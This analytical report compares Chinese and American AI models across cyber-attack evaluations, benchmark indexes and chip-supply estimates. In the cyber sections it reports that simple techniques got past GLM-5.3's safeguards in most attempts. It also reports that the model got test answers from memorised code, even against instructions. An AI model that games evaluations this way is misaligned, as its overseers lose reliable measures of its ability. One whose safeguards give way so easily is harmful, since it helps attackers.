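For the second test, the institutes used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the network, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it contained a deliberately planted route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

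The 44-point gap on ExploitBench is large, but its size depends on which American models K3 is compared with. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the American models they tested. Six days earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, both on public sale. K3 was therefore much closer to the American models of that spring than to the newest ones. The comparison is rough, since CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 changed by three points between the two reports. The institutes also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer would not have got the same help from those models, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

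The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was weak at hacking but strong in general. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on its models' answers would learn little about exploits. This is possible, but Moonshot may just have put less effort into hacking. A few weeks later, Z.ai showed how much a model could gain from additional training.

### Has the six-month lead in cybersecurity gone?

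Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4 percent, more than double GLM-5.2's, although both models had the same base. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* attributes the gain to expanded reinforcement learning. Z.ai acknowledged that the model was better at finding flaws than at completing attacks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, scored 78.0 percent in the same comparison.

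In its own assessment, published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

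Anthropic made the comparison that attracted the most attention in Washington. In April, it had restricted access to its Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, described GLM-5.3 as similarly strong at building complete exploits. AsiaOne gives the success rates as 12 percent for GLM-5.3 and 14 percent for Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and sells the more guarded product. But CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag also puts GLM-5.3 level with models from the spring, when Mythos Preview appeared.

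In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In the foreword, the two chairmen wrote that Americans could no longer count on Chinese models being "safely six months behind" in fields that matter for national security, above all cybersecurity. They cited Anthropic's comparison and the government's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model. The government's finding is weak support because it ranks GLM-5.3 against other open-weight models, not against closed American ones. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag would have been better evidence.

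The chairmen's figure of six months is reasonable but not settled. AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged in cybersecurity by six to ten months for most of 2025 and by four to seven months by July 2026, and it thought its set-up slightly underestimated the open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Six months was the lowest credible estimate in 2025 and is now towards the upper end of the range.

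GLM-5.3's scores may also overstate its skill. In tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model often reproduced code from memory even when the researchers told it not to. Irregular has seen American models rely on memory too, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between countries.

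Whether Chinese models are "safely" behind depends on what they can do as well as on how far behind they are. A six-month lag mattered little when the best American models could not build a serious exploit. By autumn 2026, it meant that anyone with enough chips could use abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare, and four months is not long for a bank or a hospital to repair its systems.

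AISI's next test had a similar result. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot released the model in October and said it had cut hacking material from the training data before publishing the weights. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, AISI found that the model still performed about as well as Mythos 5, which was four months older, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July while the ability of openly available models had risen.

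## Public indexes, and why estimates of the gap disagree

Private researchers also compare American and Chinese models, and their estimates of the gap for 2026 look irreconcilable, at seven months, four months, a few weeks, 15 percent and 3 percent. The researchers disagree more about which tests to use and how to turn scores into a gap than about how models score on a given test.

### Epoch AI's lag in months

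Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Like CAISI's method for DeepSeek V4, it uses item response theory, but it rates the difficulty of whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. It also gives each benchmark a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The scale gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. Since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year.

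Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For each day, the researchers measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month gap occurred in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

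A later Epoch AI analysis, covering January 1 to May 28, 2026, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. The leading open-weight models in that period were Chinese, so this is also a reasonable estimate of China's lag, although Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

The estimates of China's lag, first seven months and then four, can't be compared directly because the second analysis used a more lenient rule. Epoch AI's previous estimate for open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Compared with that estimate, the gap had grown slightly, though the earlier period also included strong American open models such as Meta's Llama.

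### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points in early 2026. At 14 points a year, that gap is about seven months, but Epoch AI reported four months.

Most of the difference comes from how it treated uncertainty. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If an open-weight model beat an older closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, they counted it as having caught up. A model that was probably worse could therefore count as equal. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months.

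The remaining month probably comes from how they counted time. They measured back to the last day on which the older model was the best. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.0 on the index, just above GPT-5 Pro's 150.3. OpenAI had released GPT-5 Pro more than six months earlier, but it remained the best model until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. Under this rule, K2.6 was therefore five months behind.

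A small difference in score can change such a lag by months. K2.6, China's best model, was five months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek released V4 Pro four days after K2.6, and it scored 149.2, less than two points below K2.6 and slightly below GPT-5. The American frontier had passed that level when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind. This agrees with CAISI's estimate of eight months and not with DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six, which Roy reported in *DeepSeek says its new V4 models trail OpenAI and Google by months*.

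### What a lead of 2.7 percent means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, says that the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed". It puts the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7 percent, based on scores from Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464.

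Arena's scores resemble the Elo ratings of chess players, in which only the difference between two scores has a meaning:

probability that a voter prefers the leader = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

The 2.7 percent gap depends on the arbitrary starting point of Arena's scale. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4 percent. In both cases, the leader would still be 39 points ahead, and the prediction would still be that people prefer it in about 56 percent of comparisons.

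On Stanford's figures, the best American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point gap is a lag of roughly five months, close to Epoch AI's results. DeepSeek's R1 was only five points behind in February 2025, so on this measure the gap widened over the following year.

In October 2026, several outlets reported that the US lead over China in AI had fallen to 3 percent, the lowest yet. *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, attributes the figure to Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence. Lea compared scores on the AI benchmark LiveBench. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1, and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4.

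A LiveBench score has a real zero, so this percentage means more than Stanford's. But scores bunch together as models approach the maximum of 100. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of the maximum and Anthropic's fell 16.6 points short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was about 14 percent larger. Lea himself warned that such rankings change.

Bloomberg Intelligence's earlier figures were much higher, at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. So around March, one organisation put the gap at 2.7 percent and another at 10 percent or more. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes both series without explaining that they come from different tests. Lea's series is still useful for showing the trend, because he found that the gap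 narrowed on a single benchmark during 2026.

### Was Kimi K3 only weeks behind?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026) reports that it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher.

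The next day, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", down from a conventional estimate of six to eight months, according to Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). That same month, Fedasiuk told Chow that nobody truly knew what was going on. *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, put the lag at "zero months, zero weeks".

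In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag in several ways. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and lost to Fable 5, which was 37 days older. That gives a lag of five to seven weeks. On Epoch AI's index, K3 fell between two OpenAI models from February and March. The blogger used a preliminary score, but Epoch AI later published a score of 157.3, which leaves K3 between the same two models.

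| Measure | Method | K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Nearest American models above and below | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis | Trend lines for each country | 2.9 months |
| ECI | Nearest American models above and below | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI | Trend lines for each country | 6.1 months |
| FrontierMath | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |

Even the ECI can give a shorter lag. Under Epoch AI's 5 percent rule, K3 would probably count as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, which was the best model until late April, and the lag would be slightly under three months. The index's 90 percent margin for K3 is also about five points wide, which is equivalent to about four months of American progress.

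The two indexes disagree mainly because they test different skills. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, and K3 is good at both. Moonshot's choice of tests also favoured K3. It published results for 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or agents, and none was a demanding test of pure mathematics.

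The results differed most between tests of people's preferences and tests on hard problems. When Arena asked people to compare web pages the models had coded, K3 scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the usual scale, this means people would prefer K3's page about 57 percent of the time. This Chinese lead was larger than the American lead that Stanford described as almost no gap. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39 percent, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. K3 was also well behind in the British and American hacking tests.

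K3 reached the frontier in some valuable work. On KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write code that makes good use of AI chips, scaling01 put it level with Fable 5, and that skill matters to developers who are short of chips. K3 had therefore "caught up" in web design and some kinds of programming, but not in mathematics or hacking.

Developers can also tune their models for public tests. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. Stanford HAI describes research with a similar criticism of Arena, that companies may be able to try several versions of a model privately and that training on Arena data raises a model's score. American companies can do the same, so this doesn't make every Chinese score suspect. But scaling01 found that since autumn 2025 Chinese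 developers had improved their scores on the Artificial Analysis index faster than American ones, despite having less compute. Tuning could explain some of that, as could the distillation that American companies allege or the fact that it is easier to repeat what others have already done.

For most purposes, the ECI is the better guide to how far behind K3 was, because it covers more kinds of tests and accounts for their difficulty. A company choosing a model to write software might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis ranking. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so a very large Chinese model released that month should not have been much of a surprise.

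### Release dates and unreleased models

These estimates all use release dates, although companies finish their models earlier. From February 24, 2026, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview, but the company gave it to selected outside users only in April and released the related Fable 5 to the public in June. Using Anthropic's own figures, scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index.

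Counting that model from February hardly changes K3's lag, because OpenAI released a model better than K3 on March 5. The earlier date matters more for estimating how long China will take to match the best American model. scaling01 extrapolated the Chinese trend and expected a Chinese model as good as Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's limited release and more than a year after Anthropic's staff began using it. If Moonshot kept to its own faster trend, it would have such a model in December 2026.

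A lag of this kind is a forecast, so it is less certain than a comparison with past models, but it may be more useful to an official who wants to know how long an American advantage will last. The two are also easy to confuse. A government that was correctly told K3 was five months behind could wrongly conclude that China would match the best American model in five months.

American companies released stronger models soon after K3. By September 15, K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That was almost nine points above K3, the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data at the start of September,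 and equal to more than seven months of progress at the usual rate. Newer Chinese models may have narrowed the gap. A report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that China's open-weight models were four months behind, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models on Epoch AI's actual tasks, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. A lead on an index therefore doesn't show how much more useful the leading model is.

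### Which estimates from the time of R1 were right?

With Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, R1 and later Chinese models can be measured in the same way. In the table, the shorter lag runs from the release of the first leading American model that scored higher than the Chinese model, and the longer lag runs from the release of the last leading American model that scored lower.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Last US leader below it | First US leader above it | Lag in months |
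|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 to 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-mini | 3.4 to 6.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini | o1 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 to 6.4 |
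| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The older scores are less reliable. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging all models by one set of benchmarks, because each belongs to a particular era. The ECI partly avoids this problem by linking older and newer tests, but its margin of error for Qwen2.5 is nearly eight points wide.

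R1 was closer to the American frontier than any other model in the table. The lag then grew to about seven months by late 2025 and shrank again during 2026. R1 did not end a long period in which China was years behind, because the 14-month gap of May 2024 had probably already fallen to three or four months by September, when Alibaba released Qwen2.5 and few people in Washington noticed.

Estimates in years were therefore out of date before R1. Gina Raimondo's December 2023 estimate of a "couple years" was already too long, since Epoch AI never found a gap of more than 14 months. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek and two to three months behind after its breakthrough. His second figure fits R1, but he credits DeepSeek with progress that Chinese developers had largely made by the time R1 was released.

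The claim that China might be in the lead is also inconsistent with the scores, because o1 was already on sale and scored three points higher. Dario Amodei's comparison of V3 with American models seven to ten months older was too pessimistic based on the central scores, though a gap of seven months is just within the margin of error.

The best estimates came a few months later. In April 2025, the House Select Committee quoted an unnamed executive who put the American lead at close to three months. R1 was still the best Chinese model then, and the index gives a lead of about four months. In May, Recorded Future estimated three to six months, and the index gives about five.

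## Estimates of China's access to AI chips

No public register lists the AI chips in China, and people who hold smuggled chips have good reason not to disclose them. Analysts therefore rely on company accounts, customs records and court files. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up the chips from every channel and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Analysts convert a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit calculations by that of Nvidia's H100.

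### What each kind of count misses

Company sales figures are the most reliable source. Nvidia and its rival AMD report their revenue, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines such reports with prices and analysts' estimates to work out how many chips each company sold. This works best for chips that Nvidia designed for China, such as the H800 and H20. Nvidia sold the older A100 worldwide, so analysts have to guess China's share of it. Even so, ChinaTalk's range for all legal purchases runs only from 14 percent below its central figure to 24 percent above.

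Customs data can reveal chips that the sales figures miss. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a study listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with smuggling, because smugglers breaking American rules have to deceive officials outside China but not inside it. However, trade figures give the value of servers and not the chips in them, and two countries' figures can disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

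Analysts estimate how many chips are made in China by multiplying three figures: how many silicon wafers a factory processes, how many working dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) come from each wafer, and what share of those dies end up in working chips after packaging. If an analyst sets all three figures 20 percent too high, the final count is 73 percent too high.

Smuggling estimates are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025. Some of those chips may never have reached China. For example, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. But most smuggling probably goes undetected.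 The paper assumes that about a quarter comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It combines the result with a second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells, to get a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One new case can greatly change such an estimate. ChinaTalk's central figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of equipment. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and warned that its tally was almost certainly too low.

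Data-centre records can understate or overstate China's access to AI chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the list of verified Chinese systems as a lower bound, because so much of China's computing infrastructure is hidden from outsiders. Plans can overstate access, because companies may never get the chips they plan to install. Quartz reported that Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen desert data centres.

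ChinaTalk's total has four parts:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

A second ChinaTalk writer independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

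Leaks and insiders' remarks can give an exact figure for a single company, but outsiders usually can't check it. The best-known such figure was about DeepSeek.

### Did DeepSeek have 50,000 H100s?

On January 23, 2025, three days after R1's release, Alexandr Wang told CNBC his "understanding is that DeepSeek has about fifty thousand H100s", according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs says CEO*. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied training data to American developers. He added that DeepSeek couldn't talk about the chips because having them violated export controls. Elon Musk seemed to agree, according to TipRanks' *Musk and Scale AI’s CEO Suggest that DeepSeek Has More NVDA Chips*. Nvidia, which would have been embarrassed if Wang was right, said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the rules. Saleem's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough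 Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions* reported both statements.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips, but their figure covered all "Hopper" chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100". They estimated that about 10,000 were H100s, 10,000 were H800s and the rest were H20s. TechSpot noted that many of the H20s were still on order. Wang may have heard a version of this estimate and taken "Hopper" to mean H100.

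The distinction makes a large difference to the computing power. The conversion rates below follow from ChinaTalk's figures.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | US rule on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | Legal until October 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1 | Legal until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | Licence required from April 2025; restriction lifted in July 2025 |
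| Nvidia H200 | 1 | Sales possible under conditions since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | Not for sale |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | Does not apply |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | Does not apply |

With 30,000 H20s, the estimate by Patel and colleagues becomes:

(10,000 × 1) + (10,000 × 1) + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100-equivalents

That is about half the computing power that Wang described, and only the 10,000 H100s were never legal for Nvidia to sell to DeepSeek. The conversion is fairest for training, since ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models.

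Dario Amodei used the Hopper version of the 50,000 figure in his essay but warned that "we can't be certain it is true", according to a quotation on the blog AI for Less Suffering. He guessed that the number was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote that the vast majority of the Nvidia chips used for V3 and R1 were H800s and H20s, which American rules had allowed.

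Later evidence confirms only a small part of the stock. DeepSeek's papers describe 2,048 H800s for V3, but a company can own many more chips than it uses in one training run. The House committee's figure of 60,000 came from SemiAnalysis, so it isn't a second source. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that DeepSeek's engineering choices for V3 "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". That is good evidence that DeepSeek didn't have a large group of H100s available to train V3, though it could have had some for other work. Nobody has publicly documented either the 10,000 H100s or the 50,000.

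DeepSeek may later have used banned chips. In December 2025, The Information reported that the company was using them to develop a new model. Two days after Bloomberg repeated the story, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary that DeepSeek was "now forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips". The Bloomberg headline he cited says only that DeepSeek "uses" banned chips.

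In a leaked transcript from 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly tells investors that the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If each Nvidia chip is worth 2.5 H100-equivalents, each Huawei chip would be worth 0.63. Epoch AI's average for Huawei's 2026 production is 0.59, so Liang's comparison is at least plausible.

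### How many chips does Huawei make?

In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave an estimate of Huawei's AI chip output that soon looked much too low. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an estimate of 200,000 chips a year, which TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, contrasted with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000. A week later, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House hearing that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025)). He was answering lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground, and a low number suggested that his department's controls were working, though he also warned against "a false sense of security".

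Public evidence already supported a higher estimate. CSIS had published *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* soon after R1's release. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* explains that the think tank started from the more than 2 million Ascend dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made and that ended up with Huawei. Each 910C needs two dies, so Huawei had enough for 1 million chips. About 75 percent of chips survived packaging, which leaves 750,000. This figure is a stockpile that Huawei could spread over several years, but it showed that Huawei didn't depend on what Chinese factories could make in 2025.

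In September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put Huawei's output for the year at 805,000 Ascend chips, including 653,000 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 Ascend chips. Bloomberg's sources implied only about 300,000 910Cs, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, but even that is more than Kessler's maximum for all Ascend chips.

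Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on how many AI chips it sold. The company earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. If it sold 200,000 chips, the average price was $37,500, nearly as much as the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's far more powerful B300. If it sold 800,000, the average price was about $9,400, which is much more believable.

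Kessler was estimating what Huawei could make in 2025, when it still had plenty of foreign parts. Besides TSMC's dies, Huawei used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor, from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement of American memory controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. They expected Chinese-made memory to support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, so Kessler's number would be easier to defend if he had meant chips made entirely in China.

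Patel and colleagues then made the opposite mistake. They predicted that without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, because its foreign memory would run out. They had considered slower types of memory unsuitable for leading language models. But Huawei designed its new Ascend 950PR chip around a slower memory that China can make in quantity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, half of them 950PRs.

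The 1.5 million chips are less impressive once converted to computing power:

| Company, 2026 output | Chips | H100-equivalents | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 0.59 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million | 3.9 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 percent as much total computing power. This comparison doesn't account for Huawei's less mature software, which probably makes the effective percentage even lower.

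By December 2025, the administration was using much higher estimates of Huawei's production. Bloomberg reported that officials deciding whether to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China had considered projections that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. They had also concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, correctly objected that Huawei's system needed more than five times as many chips (384 to Nvidia's 72). Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make about 430,000 910Cs in 2026. Within six months, the administration had gone from underestimating Huawei, which supported the claim that controls were working, to overestimating it, which supported selling American chips before Huawei took the market.

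### The sales rules of 2025 and 2026

Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20 chips by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require a licence for them. The department lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers sold at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips in China in the three months between the two US decisions. Nvidia answered that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Quartz reported that Kessler contradicted this claim.

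On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the profits (MeriTalk). The H200 was the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. It has nearly seven times the computing power of the H20. The formal rule, issued in January, requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips and bars a company from sending China more than half as many as it sells in the United States, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Sellers must also certify that the exports won't leave American customers short, though IFP noted that the rule gives no method for determining this.

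Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Regulatory delays held up shipments for months, so the sales had little effect at first. At a House hearing on July 14, 2026, officials confirmed for the first time that H200s had begun shipping to China, according to Legis1. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and GB300, still could not be sold there.

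Enforcement was a weakness throughout. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, prepared testimony for the same hearing, Kessler (2026) described his enforcement staff as "spread too thin", with more cases than they could handle. The unit had 299 positions, and he wanted 669. An official asking for money has a reason to stress such problems, but 25 enforcement officers abroad is very few for a worldwide trade. Kessler gave no new estimate of Huawei's output.

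### Chips in other countries

A Chinese company can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet. American rules generally permit this, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose. This remote use is the largest item in ChinaTalk's count, mainly because of data centres in South-East Asia, such as one in Johor, Malaysia, that serves ByteDance. It is also among the least certain items. ChinaTalk asked all four big American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

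ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on these chips, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that Chinese limits on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle. The objection seems right, since chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and engineers in China only need to send instructions and receive results.

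The White House has since accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of doing this. On July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote on X that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He said this broke American export rules, and he also accused Moonshot of copying from an Anthropic model (Stan (2026), in *White House*).

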